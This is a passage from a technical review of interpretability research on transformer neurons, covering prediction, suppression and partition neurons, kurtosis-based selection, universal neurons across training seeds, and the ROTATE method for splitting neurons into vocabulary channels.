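The fifth row of the table shows a neuron that strongly raises one small set of tokens and lowers another equally small set by the same amount. Its kurtosis is as high as a prediction or suppression neuron's, but its skew is zero because the two tails cancel. Its variance is much lower than that of the neuron that splits the vocabulary in half. None of the three names fits it. If a study selected neurons by kurtosis and named them by the sign of the skew, a slight imbalance between the tails would decide whether this one counted as a prediction or a suppression neuron.

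The sixth row is more misleading because its skew is clearly positive. A neuron with this projection would count as a prediction neuron, although it lowers 350 tokens by ten standard deviations. The 100 raised tokens dominate the skew because they are twice as far from the centre, and cubing that distance gives each of them eight times the weight of a lowered token.

Bloom and Lin found a real feature of this kind while looking for features that favoured common boys' names over girls' names. Feature 2896 scored highly, but it raised male terms more generally, including titles such as "Mr", and its ten lowest tokens were strongly associated with women. The feature had no negative skew, so a search for suppression features would have missed it. They call it a plausible exception to the rule that the two ends of a projection are seldom both interpretable.

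*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* found a close correlation between kurtosis and absolute skew, which suggests that coherent tails on both sides are uncommon in neurons. But the correlation covers all neurons, so a minority could still have two strong tails. A researcher can find these by examining each tail separately, for example by counting the tokens more than five standard deviations above the mean and those more than five below it.

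### What a list of the lowest tokens can show

Interpretability tools often display the ten highest and ten lowest tokens of a projection. The bottom list always contains ten tokens with negative values, even if the neuron is untrained or suppresses nothing in particular. In a sample of 50,000 independent Gaussian values, the lowest is typically about 4.2 standard deviations below the mean and the tenth lowest about 3.5. Avrahamy and colleagues found that the median excess kurtosis of the neurons in OLMo-2-7B was close to zero before training, as it would be for Gaussian projections.

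A sparse-autoencoder feature in layer 8 of the smallest GPT-2 illustrates the problem. Its page is on Neuronpedia, a website that displays such lists for many models. The projection is calculated the same way for a feature as for a neuron.

| Rank | Highest tokens | Lowest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | whatsoever (1.47) | ahime (−0.83) |
| 2 | nor (1.32) | yssey (−0.79) |
| 10 | wrongdoing (0.93) | igma (−0.65) |

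The top list also includes "anything", "anybody", "anymore" and "slightest", which often occur in negative sentences. The bottom list consists mostly of word fragments with no evident connection, and it appears to be noise, judging by its values. If −0.83 is the lowest of 50,000 Gaussian values centred on zero, the standard deviation is about 0.2, and the tenth-lowest value should be about −0.7, close to the actual −0.65. On the same scale, "whatsoever" is more than seven standard deviations above the mean, and "wrongdoing", in tenth place, is nearly five above. The feature therefore has a distinct upper tail, while its lowest values look like the ordinary extremes of the main distribution.

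Other studies have found the same contrast. Bloom and Lin describe the lowest tokens of their features as often uninterpretable. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored sparse-autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B by their effect on the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers to prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A feature could therefore score as well by lowering the wrong answer as by raising the right one. Even so, the tokens that the top features raised were related to the concept, while most of the tokens they lowered were uninterpretable. The evidence is limited, since they inspected about 50 features for each of roughly 20 prompts and found only 13 that they could interpret.

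A larger test in the same paper shows that the lowest-ranked tokens can still be meaningful. Zhou and colleagues projected the outputs of attention layers and had a language model judge whether any of the ten highest tokens fitted the negated phrase. In over 80% of examples, at least one middle layer had such a token. They also checked the ten lowest tokens for words related to the concept being negated and found a match in over 30% of examples. For prompts about things not in Europe, the lowest tokens included "Europeans", "european" and "europe". These percentages overstate how often a whole list is coherent, because one match in one layer was enough to count. Still, three variants of one word are much stronger evidence of a meaningful list than fragments such as "ahime".

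Distance from the bulk and coherence are separate kinds of evidence, and a bottom list is most convincing when it has both. A single token far below the rest may be a glitch token. A coherent list whose values are no lower than expected from a Gaussian could reflect a weak effect on a real group, or chance. Coherence often arises by chance because tokens with related meanings tend to have similar unembedding vectors, so even a random direction tends to move them together. In the annotation experiment by Geva and colleagues, students found some concepts even in the lists of random vectors. A fair test therefore compares a bottom list with the lists that random directions produce under the same unembedding matrix.

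A list of ten tokens can also miss an effect that is spread over a large group. If a neuron lowers 350 year tokens by an average of just one standard deviation, skew and kurtosis barely change, and only one or two years are likely to be among the ten lowest tokens. But if the values were independent, an average shift of this size across 350 tokens would be about 19 times its standard error. Related tokens are similar, so their values are not independent and the real evidence is weaker than that, but a test of the whole group can still detect the shift.

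Bloom and Lin adapted such a test from genetics, where researchers use it to check whether a known set of genes is unusually active. The researcher chooses a set of tokens in advance and goes through the projection from highest to lowest value. A running total rises at each token in the set and falls at each token outside it. If the set's tokens cluster near either end, the total moves far from zero. Judging by its top tokens, one feature seemed to raise two-letter capitalized tokens, but the test and a histogram indicated that it raised all-capital tokens in general.

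The test depends on the quality of the token sets. An automatic tagger had wrongly labelled "Viking" and "String" as "-ing" verbs, so they appeared as exceptions to a feature that raised the logits of real "-ing" verbs. Another feature scored highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles, which share many tokens, so the scores couldn't show which it favoured. Bloom and Lin didn't calculate significance levels or correct for testing many sets on thousands of features, and they treat high scores as candidates for closer inspection.

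## Suppression and partition neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia

A neuron with a clear lower tail could be an accident of one training run, because two runs on the same text end with different weights if they start from different random ones. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for neurons that reappear in independently trained models, expecting these neurons to be easier to interpret. They then examined the neurons' projections and found the prediction, suppression and partition types.

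### Matching neurons across training runs

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" compares five versions of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, which differ only in the random seed that set their starting weights. It records every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, and correlates each neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four of the same size. Two neurons with a correlation near 1 fire on the same inputs.

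With tens of thousands of candidates, even a neuron with no real counterpart will have a fairly high best correlation. As a baseline, the researchers multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which turns every unit into a random mixture of the layer's neurons. If two models shared only the overall information in a layer, and not individual neurons, these mixtures would match about as well as the neurons do. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the average difference over the four other models $m$:

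$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is a correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ is a correlation with a random mixture. The researchers call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, and concede that they have no principled basis for this cutoff. They ran the same analysis on Pythia-160M, one of a family of models openly released by the research group EleutherAI.

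| Model | Layers | Neurons | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 36,864 | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 98,304 | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 36,864 | 1.26% |

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons passed the test for universality, or 1.27% of the total, which is slightly more than the percentage the paper reports. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but size can't be the whole explanation. Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small but less than a third of its share of universal neurons. The two models differ in training text, numerical precision and the way they encode position, among other things.

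The neurons that did pass usually had a counterpart in every model. On average, the best of a universal neuron's four matches had a correlation only about 0.1 higher than the worst. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights and to fire rarely. Many of them respond to a single word, and for 18 of the 26 letters, at least one neuron responds mainly to that letter.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the correlation analysis on five GPT-2 small models at three points in training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.56% at halfway and 5.71% at three quarters. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 4.16% above, because the replication used 5 million tokens and judged each pair of models separately. More than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at the next checkpoint, rising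 to more than 90% in the last two layers. Suppression neurons are most common in the last layers, so they may be similarly stable, but the study didn't sort neurons by their projections.

The paper also reports that switching off all universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this result would mean that GPT-2 small hardly needs about 95% of its neurons, which is difficult to believe. In any case, the largest effects came from the first layer, far from any suppression neurons.

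In the 2024 results, the count of 1,253 and the example neurons come from the GPT-2 medium model with random seed 21. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) excluded that model from its analysis, citing a "known issue", and kept the other four. This is less of a concern for the layer-by-layer statistics below, because they average over all five models and vary little between them.

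### The three example neurons

To identify what universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues had written several hundred automated tests. Each test uses a yes-or-no property, such as whether a token contains a digit or consists of capital letters. They then ran these tests on the neurons' projections. The score is the share of the variance that disappears when the test splits the tokens by the property:

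$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma_0^2+\beta\,\sigma_1^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of tokens with the property, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are the variances among tokens with and without it, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance over the whole vocabulary. A score of 1 means the property completely accounts for the projection.

The score favours large groups, so a neuron that very cleanly suppresses a small group of tokens can still have a modest score. For a vocabulary made of two equal Gaussian halves whose centres are 4 standard deviations apart, the property that separates the halves scores 0.80. If a neuron instead lowers 350 out of 50,000 tokens to ten standard deviations below the mean of the rest, which are Gaussian, the property that picks out those 350 scores only 0.41. At six standard deviations it scores 0.20, although hardly any other token would be that low.

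The paper illustrates the three types with one neuron each:

| Type | Tokens raised | Tokens lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Whole numbers from 1700 to 2050 | None in particular |
| Suppression | None in particular | Tokens containing an opening parenthesis |
| Partition | Tokens that begin with a space | Tokens that don't |

The numbers in the first row are mostly used as years, and a different neuron lowers the logits of numbers in the same range. Other neurons in the paper act on second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers.

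A leading space usually marks the start of a new word, so a partition neuron that separates tokens with a leading space from those without one adjusts how likely the model is to begin a new word instead of continuing the current one or adding punctuation. Only the gap between the two groups matters, so saying that the neuron suppresses tokens without a space is no more accurate than saying that it promotes tokens with one.

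Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers of GPT-2 medium belonged to one of the three types. But only about 1% of the model's neurons are universal, and the examples are presumably among the clearest of those. The researchers also had to look at the other 99% to find out how common the types are.

### Suppression at the end of the network

They computed the skew and kurtosis of the cosine similarities for every neuron in all five GPT-2 medium models, nearly half a million neurons. Prediction neurons became steadily more common from about the middle of the network onwards. At the very end, the balance shifted abruptly to a much larger number of suppression neurons. The pattern was very similar across the five models.

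GPT-2's tied embeddings allow another explanation of this pattern. The model uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to turn the final residual stream into logits. If a neuron's output weights point away from the vector for "1970", the neuron may be lowering the chance that "1970" comes next, or it may be removing what remains in the stream of a "1970" that the model has just read, and the projection has the same value in both cases.

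Pythia models have separate input and output matrices, so projecting through the output matrix doesn't automatically project onto the input tokens. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same pattern. This makes it unlikely that tied embeddings produce the depth pattern, although any particular GPT-2 neuron could still be removing an input token. They varied model size but not the random seed. Researchers could test both with the PolyPythia models, which include ten seeds for each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters.

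On this basis, the paper revises Geva and colleagues' conclusion that feed-forward layers build predictions by promoting concepts, arguing that late layers also suppress them. The earlier study had already noted strong downward pushes in GPT-2's last two layers, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Their methods also differed, as the earlier study recorded logit effects while the model ran and the later one mostly classified weights. A count of suppression neurons doesn't show how much probability they remove, since a neuron that rarely fires contributes little.

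### The same pattern in newer models

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* built the depth pattern into a general account of how transformers work. Its experiments began with whole layers. When the researchers deleted a layer or swapped two neighbouring ones, models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-choice accuracy, and most of the damage came from interventions near the beginning or end. They proposed four overlapping stages:

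| Stage | What the layers do |
|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names |
| Feature engineering | Build up information about meaning and context |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn that information into candidate next tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Remove what is no longer useful and settle the prediction |

Prediction neurons characterize the third stage and suppression neurons the fourth. A revised version of the paper covers sixteen models, including Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In these models, prediction neurons appear around the midpoint and are densest about 85% of the way through the layers. They become less common over the last tenth, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the final few layers.

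The density of prediction and suppression neurons varies a lot between models. In the best of Microsoft's Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, at least five times the density in GPT-2 and three times that in Pythia. Phi-1 has fewer prediction neurons than Phi-1.5, although both have 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers, so the difference probably comes from training, though the paper doesn't isolate the cause. The densities aren't exact, because glitch tokens can raise the kurtosis of many neurons at once.

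Looped models run the same block of layers several times before producing an output, and most also have a few closing layers that run only once. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that prediction and suppression neurons tend to sit in those closing layers. Ouro, which has no closing layers, has them inside the repeated block instead. Both types therefore seem to occur wherever a model converts its internal state into a prediction. However, some of the looped models began as ordinary ones and may have inherited their final layers.

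Llama, Qwen and most other recent models have gated neurons, which can have negative activations and then raise the tokens that their weights appear to lower. For these models, the counts describe the weights but don't establish whether the neurons usually raise or lower those tokens. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* provides some independent evidence of a change near the output. It compared the input and output weights of neurons in twelve gated models. In early-middle layers, neurons tended to write in the direction they read, and in later layers they tended more towards writing in the opposite direction.

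### Sparse autoencoder features

The same statistics work on any direction in the residual stream. Bloom and Lin used them to sort their layer 8 features into four groups:

| Group | Statistics | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | High kurtosis, low standard deviation | Raises a few tokens, such as closing brackets or quotation marks |
| Prediction | High skew, moderate standard deviation | Raises a larger set, such as digits or one verb form |
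| Partition | High standard deviation, low kurtosis | Splits tokens by leading space and capital letter |
| Suppression | Negative skew, low kurtosis | Lowers a broad set of tokens |

The first two groups together correspond to the prediction neurons of Gurnee and colleagues. No group sharply lowers the logits of a small set of tokens, as the parenthesis neuron does. This may be because layer 8 is about two thirds of the way through the model, and suppression neurons become common only at the end. A neuron's output weights, which describe a change to the residual stream, are also a more natural place to find suppression than these features, which came from the stream itself and describe what it contains at that point.

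Bloom and Lin didn't count the features in each group or set exact cutoffs. Their search for features that act on known token sets covered only the 5,000 features with the highest skew, which would exclude most features with a long lower tail. The post therefore shows that the statistics carry over to features, but gives little evidence of how common suppression is among them.

### Why a model would lower the right answer

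Surprisingly, a neuron that lowers the logits of year tokens is especially active just before a year such as "1970". Gurnee and colleagues found this by sorting the activations of suppression neurons by the token that came next.

Their explanation has four steps:

1. Suppression neurons fire more often before the tokens they lower.
2. Many neurons act on the same class of tokens, some raising it and some lowering it.
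3. A suppression neuron therefore probably fires when a token from its class is "plausible but not certain".
4. The neurons act as an ensemble. Each makes a noisy estimate with partly independent errors, and together they give a more reliable and better calibrated probability that the next token is, say, a year.

The first two steps are observations. The third is an intuition about the first, and the fourth is a hypothesis.

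The third step is reasonable because a neuron can fire much more often before years than before other tokens, and suppressing years can still usually be correct when it fires. Suppose that years make up 0.5% of next tokens, and that a neuron fires before half of all years but only 1% of other tokens. It is fifty times as likely to fire before a year as before another token, but only about 20% of its firings precede a year, because other tokens are so much more common. In the other 80%, lowering the logits of years is correct.

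The fourth step needs more. If $n$ estimates each have an error variance of $s^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $r$, the variance of their average is

$$s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

With ten neurons and independent errors, the typical error falls to 32% of a single neuron's. With a correlation of 0.5 it falls only to 74%, and adding more neurons can't bring it below 71%. Neurons in one layer all read the same residual stream, so their errors could easily be correlated, but Gurnee and colleagues didn't measure this correlation. They found very few neurons with nearly identical weights, which fits an ensemble better than duplication. Neurons with different weights can still make the same mistakes, though. They also didn't compare the model's probabilities for years with how often years occur, which a claim about calibration requires.

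Neurons of both signs could also exist because of GPT-2's activation function. GeLU never gives a value below about −0.17, so a neuron can push strongly in only one direction. A model that sometimes has to raise the logits of years and sometimes lower them therefore needs at least two neurons, even if neither makes errors.

Late suppression might instead correct what earlier layers have overdone. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major open models. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a similar sequence during training, but in attention heads rather than neurons. It reports 15 heads that reduce support for a repeated name in one fully trained model with 160 million parameters, and 14 in another. These heads became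 strongly helpful only late in training, whereas the heads that copy names were already harmful during an early period of failure. An overshoot followed by a correction would explain why suppression neurons fire before the tokens they suppress, without assuming independent votes.

A third possibility is that the neurons shift probability between members of a class, as in the earlier example where lowering the logits of three years by different amounts made "1999" more likely. The paper's averages over each class can't distinguish this from raising or lowering the probability of the class as a whole.

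*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* tested the ensemble idea more directly in GPT-2 XL by training simple classifiers to predict from neuron activations whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single-neuron classifiers used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model itself. Classifiers that combined several prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and better than the model. So the activations contain complementary information, as an ensemble requires. But the classifiers learned their own way of combining the neurons, which may differ from the model's. They also predicted only whether the next token would end in "-ing", while the model has to choose from its whole vocabulary.

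A second experiment ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating layers in the later half made the model's predictions more concentrated, and repeating those at 80% to 90% of the depth improved benchmark scores. This fits the idea that late layers sharpen the prediction, but the repeated blocks also contain prediction neurons and attention heads, so the result can't be attributed to suppression neurons alone.

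Sharpening a prediction is also different from calibrating it. A neuron that lowers one token's logit can make the model less confident in one context and more confident in another. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and the neuron lowers one token's logit by 1.8. If that token starts at 90%, it falls to 60%, and the entropy, which measures how spread out the prediction is, rises from 0.33 to 0.67. If it starts at 30%, it falls to 7%, and the entropy drops from 0.61 to 0.24. The NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, renamed the last stage "residual calibration" and called the four stages a hypothesis. An earlier version had called them a framework.

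Late suppression can also be a mistake. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied models that fail to count the characters in a word even though their intermediate layers represent the correct count. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last two layers override that count. The final MLP layer suppresses about 8% of the probability, the MLP layer before it 4%, and the final layer's attention heads 9%. So a late drop in the right answer's probability isn't necessarily useful calibration. The ensemble hypothesis could still hold, because a mechanism that improves predictions on average can fail on an unusual task.

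Not every late drop comes from MLP neurons. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) conjectured that MLPs in layers 28 to 35 caused one such drop. The researchers then replaced each layer's MLP output with its output from a contrasting prompt, and no single layer produced a comparably large effect. This test could have missed many small contributions spread over several layers, but the result is evidence against inferring a neuron's role from its depth alone.

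## Whether high kurtosis shows that a neuron encodes one concept

Gurnee and colleagues used kurtosis to pick out neurons worth examining. Avrahamy and colleagues go further and treat high kurtosis in a neuron's projection as a signal that the neuron is monosemantic, meaning that it encodes a single concept. Getting from the number to that conclusion takes four steps:

1. High kurtosis means that the neuron moves a few tokens much more than the rest.
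2. Those tokens are related.
3. A set of related tokens is one concept.
4. The neuron therefore encodes that concept.

Avrahamy and colleagues claim only a correlation, which could hold even if some of these steps often fail. But anyone who calls a particular neuron monosemantic because of its kurtosis assumes that all four hold for that neuron.

### One token can be enough

Suppose 49,999 tokens have Gaussian projection values with a standard deviation of 1, and one token has a value of 30. That token adds $30^4/50{,}000 = 16.2$ to the average fourth power. It also raises the variance by about 2%, so the excess kurtosis is about 15.5. A search for neurons with excess kurtosis above 10 would select this neuron, although it has no group of tokens to interpret.

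The effect depends on vocabulary size. Among the 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 2 models, the same outlier gives an excess kurtosis of only about 3, so reaching a cutoff chosen for GPT-2 takes a larger outlier there.

Glitch tokens are the likeliest lone outliers, which is why Avrahamy and colleagues mask a list of known ones before their search begins.

### From extreme tokens to one concept

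Kurtosis doesn't depend on which tokens have the extreme values. If a year neuron's projection values were shuffled at random among all tokens, the neuron would lower the logits of 350 unrelated tokens, but its kurtosis would be the same.

Real neurons can't assign logit effects to tokens arbitrarily, however, because their output weight vectors have far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, and related tokens tend to have similar unembedding vectors. The tokens with the most extreme effects are therefore often related, but this is because of the structure of the unembedding matrix, which kurtosis doesn't measure.

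A researcher can check directly whether a neuron encodes one concept. *TopK Language Models* (2025) defines a measure called semantic entropy, which compares the embeddings of every pair of the tokens that activate a neuron most and gives more weight to pairs of common tokens. The same comparison would work for the tokens in the tail of a projection.

Kurtosis also doesn't measure how many concepts a neuron encodes. In the earlier example with Gaussian noise, 350 tokens at −10 gave an excess kurtosis of 22. The kurtosis is the same whether all 350 are years or half are years and half are pronouns.

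Mixing many concepts does lower kurtosis. Suppose a projection is the sum of $n$ independent projections, each with variance $\sigma^2$ and excess kurtosis $\kappa$. The variance of the sum is $n\sigma^2$. The fourth cumulant, which is excess kurtosis before division by the squared variance, also adds up, to $n\kappa\sigma^4$. The excess kurtosis of the sum is therefore

$$\frac{n\kappa\sigma^4}{(n\sigma^2)^2} = \frac{\kappa}{n}$$

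A neuron that encodes ten concepts, each with an excess kurtosis of 60, would have an excess kurtosis of 6. A neuron that encodes a single, less extreme concept could have the same value, so we can't tell the two apart from kurtosis alone.

Low kurtosis values are even more ambiguous. A value near zero could come from a neuron that mixes many concepts or from an untrained neuron that encodes nothing. A partition neuron can have a negative value but a simple description. Entropy neurons, which change the model's confidence while barely moving any logit directly, may have no meaningful projection. Avrahamy and colleagues list components of this kind as outside the scope of their method.

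It is also unclear what counts as one concept. In toy models, researchers choose the features, so they can measure exactly how much of a neuron's activation comes from a single feature. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) divides a neuron's activation on its strongest feature by the sum of its activations on all features, and calls the neuron monosemantic if the result is above 0.999. This requires a complete list of features, which nobody has for a real language model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, point out that a neuron can be monosemantic or polysemantic depending on how a researcher defines a concept. Their colleague Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function, where a pole is either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron. He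 adds that the figure varies with the threshold for weak activations and with what one views as "one thing".

### Evidence from known concept vectors

The main evidence for the correlation comes from neurons that other researchers had already linked to a concept. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, collected "concept vectors", which are output weights whose highest-scoring tokens clearly belong to one concept, such as Harry Potter. Avrahamy and colleagues compared the kurtosis of these vectors with that of random neurons from the same layers. The median concept vector was at the 90th percentile for kurtosis in Llama-2-7B and at the 95th in OLMo-7B.

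This difference is clear, but it is limited evidence about an individual neuron. In Llama, half of the concept vectors have a kurtosis above the concept vectors' median, compared with 10% of random neurons, so a value above that level multiplies the odds that a neuron is a concept vector by five. In OLMo the factor is ten. But the starting odds are very low, since Hong and colleagues found only 105 concept vectors in Llama, spread over 16 layers that contain about 176,000 neurons. If the random sample is representative, about 17,600 neurons in these layers have a higher kurtosis than the median concept vector, and only about 52 of them are known concept vectors. The search was not meant to be exhaustive, so many of the others could also encode concepts. A lower kurtosis doesn't rule out a concept vector either, since half of the known ones have a lower kurtosis than the top tenth of random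 neurons.

How Hong and colleagues chose the vectors also limits the comparison. Each model has 352,256 neurons, so they first dropped 30% of each layer based on the average value of the projection. This average doesn't affect the softmax output, so it is an odd measure of how strongly a neuron promotes a concept. GPT-4 then rated how clearly each remaining neuron's top 200 tokens expressed a concept, and the researchers picked the final candidates by hand. The comparison therefore shows that neurons with coherent top tokens tend to have high kurtosis. It provides no direct evidence about suppression neurons, because no neurons were chosen for having coherent bottom tokens.

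Hong and colleagues tested whether the candidate vectors affected the model's behaviour. They added random noise to one vector at a time and asked the model ten questions about that vector's concept, along with questions about five other concepts. They kept a vector only if the noise substantially changed the answers about its own concept and left the others similar. In Llama, 19.2% of the 130 candidates failed, and in OLMo, 26.5% of the 245 did. These vectors had clearly related top tokens but lacked the selective effect that the tokens suggested. Hong and colleagues also note that a vector that passes may hold only part of the knowledge about its concept, or may encode other concepts as well.

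Kurtosis is more useful for choosing which neurons to test. *CRANE* (2026) uses it this way in looking for neurons that a multilingual model needs for a particular language. The study ranks neurons by the kurtosis of their relevance scores over many inputs, rather than over the vocabulary. The cutoff only limits how many neurons the researchers then test by intervention.

### Kurtosis during training

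Avrahamy and colleagues also followed OLMo-2-7B through 4 trillion tokens of training. The median kurtosis of its neurons started near zero, rose sharply early on and then levelled off. The highest values developed in the middle layers (around 15 to 20) and the final layers. They conclude that the heavy tails come from training and are not an artefact of the projection.

But the unembedding matrix also changes during training. If some tokens' vectors become much longer than others, even random directions will have higher kurtosis. All layers share one unembedding matrix, so the differences between layers must come from the neurons, but the overall rise in kurtosis could come from either the neurons or the matrix. Projecting random vectors through the matrix at each checkpoint would show how much of the rise comes from the neurons.

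### How ROTATE splits a neuron

If mixing concepts lowers kurtosis, then searching for high kurtosis near a neuron's weights might recover the separate concepts. Avrahamy and colleagues built a method called ROTATE on this idea. It needs only the model's weights and no text. For a neuron with weights $w$, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random vector $h$ and use it to turn $w$ into a new vector $v$ of the same length.
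2. Project $v$ onto the vocabulary, calculate the kurtosis of the result, and measure the angle between $v$ and $w$.
3. Adjust $h$ by gradient descent, for up to 3,000 steps, to raise the kurtosis without moving too far from $w$. The final $v$ is a "vocabulary channel".
4. Mask the tokens with the most extreme values in this channel, so that they no longer count towards the kurtosis.
5. Return to the original $w$ and search again, for 50 rounds in total.

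The quantity that gradient descent minimizes is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda\log\bigl(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(vU)\bigr) + 1 - \cos(w,v)$$

where $vU$ is the projection of $v$ and $\mathrm{Kurt}$ is excess kurtosis. The first term rewards heavy tails, and the rest penalizes turning away from the neuron. The logarithm keeps a few huge outliers from dominating, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two aims. With $\lambda$ at 0.3, the best setting in their tests, doubling $1+\mathrm{Kurt}$ is worth a drop of about 0.21 in cosine similarity. Raising excess kurtosis from 0 to 27 is worth a drop of 1, which is enough to pay for a channel perpendicular to the neuron. The loss therefore ties a channel to its neuron only loosely.

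The turn itself is a Householder reflection:

$$R = I - \frac{2hh^{T}}{\|h\|^2}$$

The transformation reverses the part of a vector that lies along $h$ and leaves the rest alone, so the length stays the same. This is a reflection, although the method's name calls it a rotation. For any target $v$ of the same length as $w$, choosing $h = w - v$ makes the reflection turn $w$ into exactly $v$. A single reflection can therefore reach every direction, which explains why adding another one made almost no difference in the tests.

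Masking matters much more. Without it, nearly every round found the same channel again, and after 20 rounds the channels accounted for only 19% of the length of the neuron's weights, compared with 78% with masking. In the best-scoring setting, the mask covers all tokens more than four standard deviations from the channel's mean.

Two further results suggest that the channels are stable. Four runs from different random starts found largely the same channels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between matched ones. Together, 50 channels rebuild the original weights with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The second result is weaker than it looks, because the loss pulls every channel towards $w$. Fifty vectors that each have a cosine of 0.4 with $w$, and are otherwise unrelated, also add up to a vector with a cosine of 0.95 with $w$.

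Across 20 Gemma neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens fell outside the top 200 of the neuron's own projection. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, so nearly half were in the lower half of the neuron's list. Avrahamy and colleagues present this low overlap as a strength, because ROTATE finds tokens that a direct projection would miss. But only a test on the running model can show whether these tokens have anything to do with the neuron.

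### How well the channels describe a neuron

Avrahamy and colleagues tested ROTATE on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. The neurons in these models are gated, so each has two sets of input weights. Most of the tests use the gate weights, which control whether the neuron fires.

A language model wrote a description of each channel from its top tokens and the texts that matched it best. The faithfulness test used another prompt to generate 40 sentences that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more. The completeness test gave a language model a text that activated the neuron and five descriptions, one for the matching channel and four taken from other neurons. The model had to pick the matching channel's description.

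| Method | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Faithfulness** | | | | |
| ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Best sparse-autoencoder baseline | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Chance | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| **Completeness** | | | | |
| ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Best sparse-autoencoder baseline | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
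| Chance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

ROTATE scored highest in every column, but more than half of the channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test, even though about a fifth of random descriptions pass it. ROTATE used 50 channels per neuron and the baseline used 15 features, which probably helped ROTATE on completeness, since a larger set is more likely to contain a close match for any given text.

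Two simpler methods did much worse on Gemma. One took the 50 highest tokens of the neuron's own projection as a channel, masked them and repeated the process. It scored 0.10 on faithfulness and 4% on completeness, well below the 20% expected from guessing. The other was FastICA, a standard algorithm for separating mixed signals that also maximizes kurtosis. Avrahamy and colleagues ran it on the embeddings of the tokens most and least similar to the neuron's weights, and it scored 0.25 and 0.18, at or near chance. So high kurtosis alone doesn't guarantee a useful description. It seems to need measuring over the whole vocabulary, in directions anchored to the neuron. The samples were small, with 20 neurons for the token lists and 40 for FastICA.

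Avrahamy and colleagues also removed individual channels from the gate weights. They assigned each of a neuron's 1,000 most activating inputs to the channel most closely aligned with it. Removing that channel brought the neuron's activation on the input close to zero, while removing a different one left it nearly unchanged. This difference is partly due to how the inputs were assigned, because removing a direction always has a larger effect on inputs that lie strongly along it.

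They tested output weights differently, multiplying them by 400 and inserting them at the start of the model in place of a token's vector, after a prompt that led the model to repeat words. They then measured the share of generated words that were among a channel's top 50 tokens. Removing the channel lowered this share by 87% to 90%. Removing another channel raised it by 14% to 24% on average, but with a standard deviation of 55 to 60 percentage points, so some channels clearly interfere with each other. The experiment shows what the model can decode from the weights when they replace a word, but not how the neuron changes the next-token probabilities when it fires normally in its own layer.

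Finally, they combined the channel descriptions into one description per neuron and compared it with descriptions from other methods on 150 Llama neurons. A language model judged which description better explained an activating text. On moderately activating texts, those ranked 100 to 500, ROTATE won 63% to 69% of comparisons against a strong method based on the most activating texts. On the top 100 texts, it was nearly level with a method that combines activating texts and projected tokens.

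The judge's instructions probably helped ROTATE, because a description could win if at least one of its themes fit the text, and the judge was told not to penalize themes that didn't fit. One winning description covers sleep, returning, bursting, central locations, hanging and code that filters arrays, which gives it many chances to match. Even if it is accurate, it describes a neuron with many concepts, so the win rates support splitting neurons into parts more than reading a whole neuron as one concept.

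### How ROTATE treats suppressed tokens

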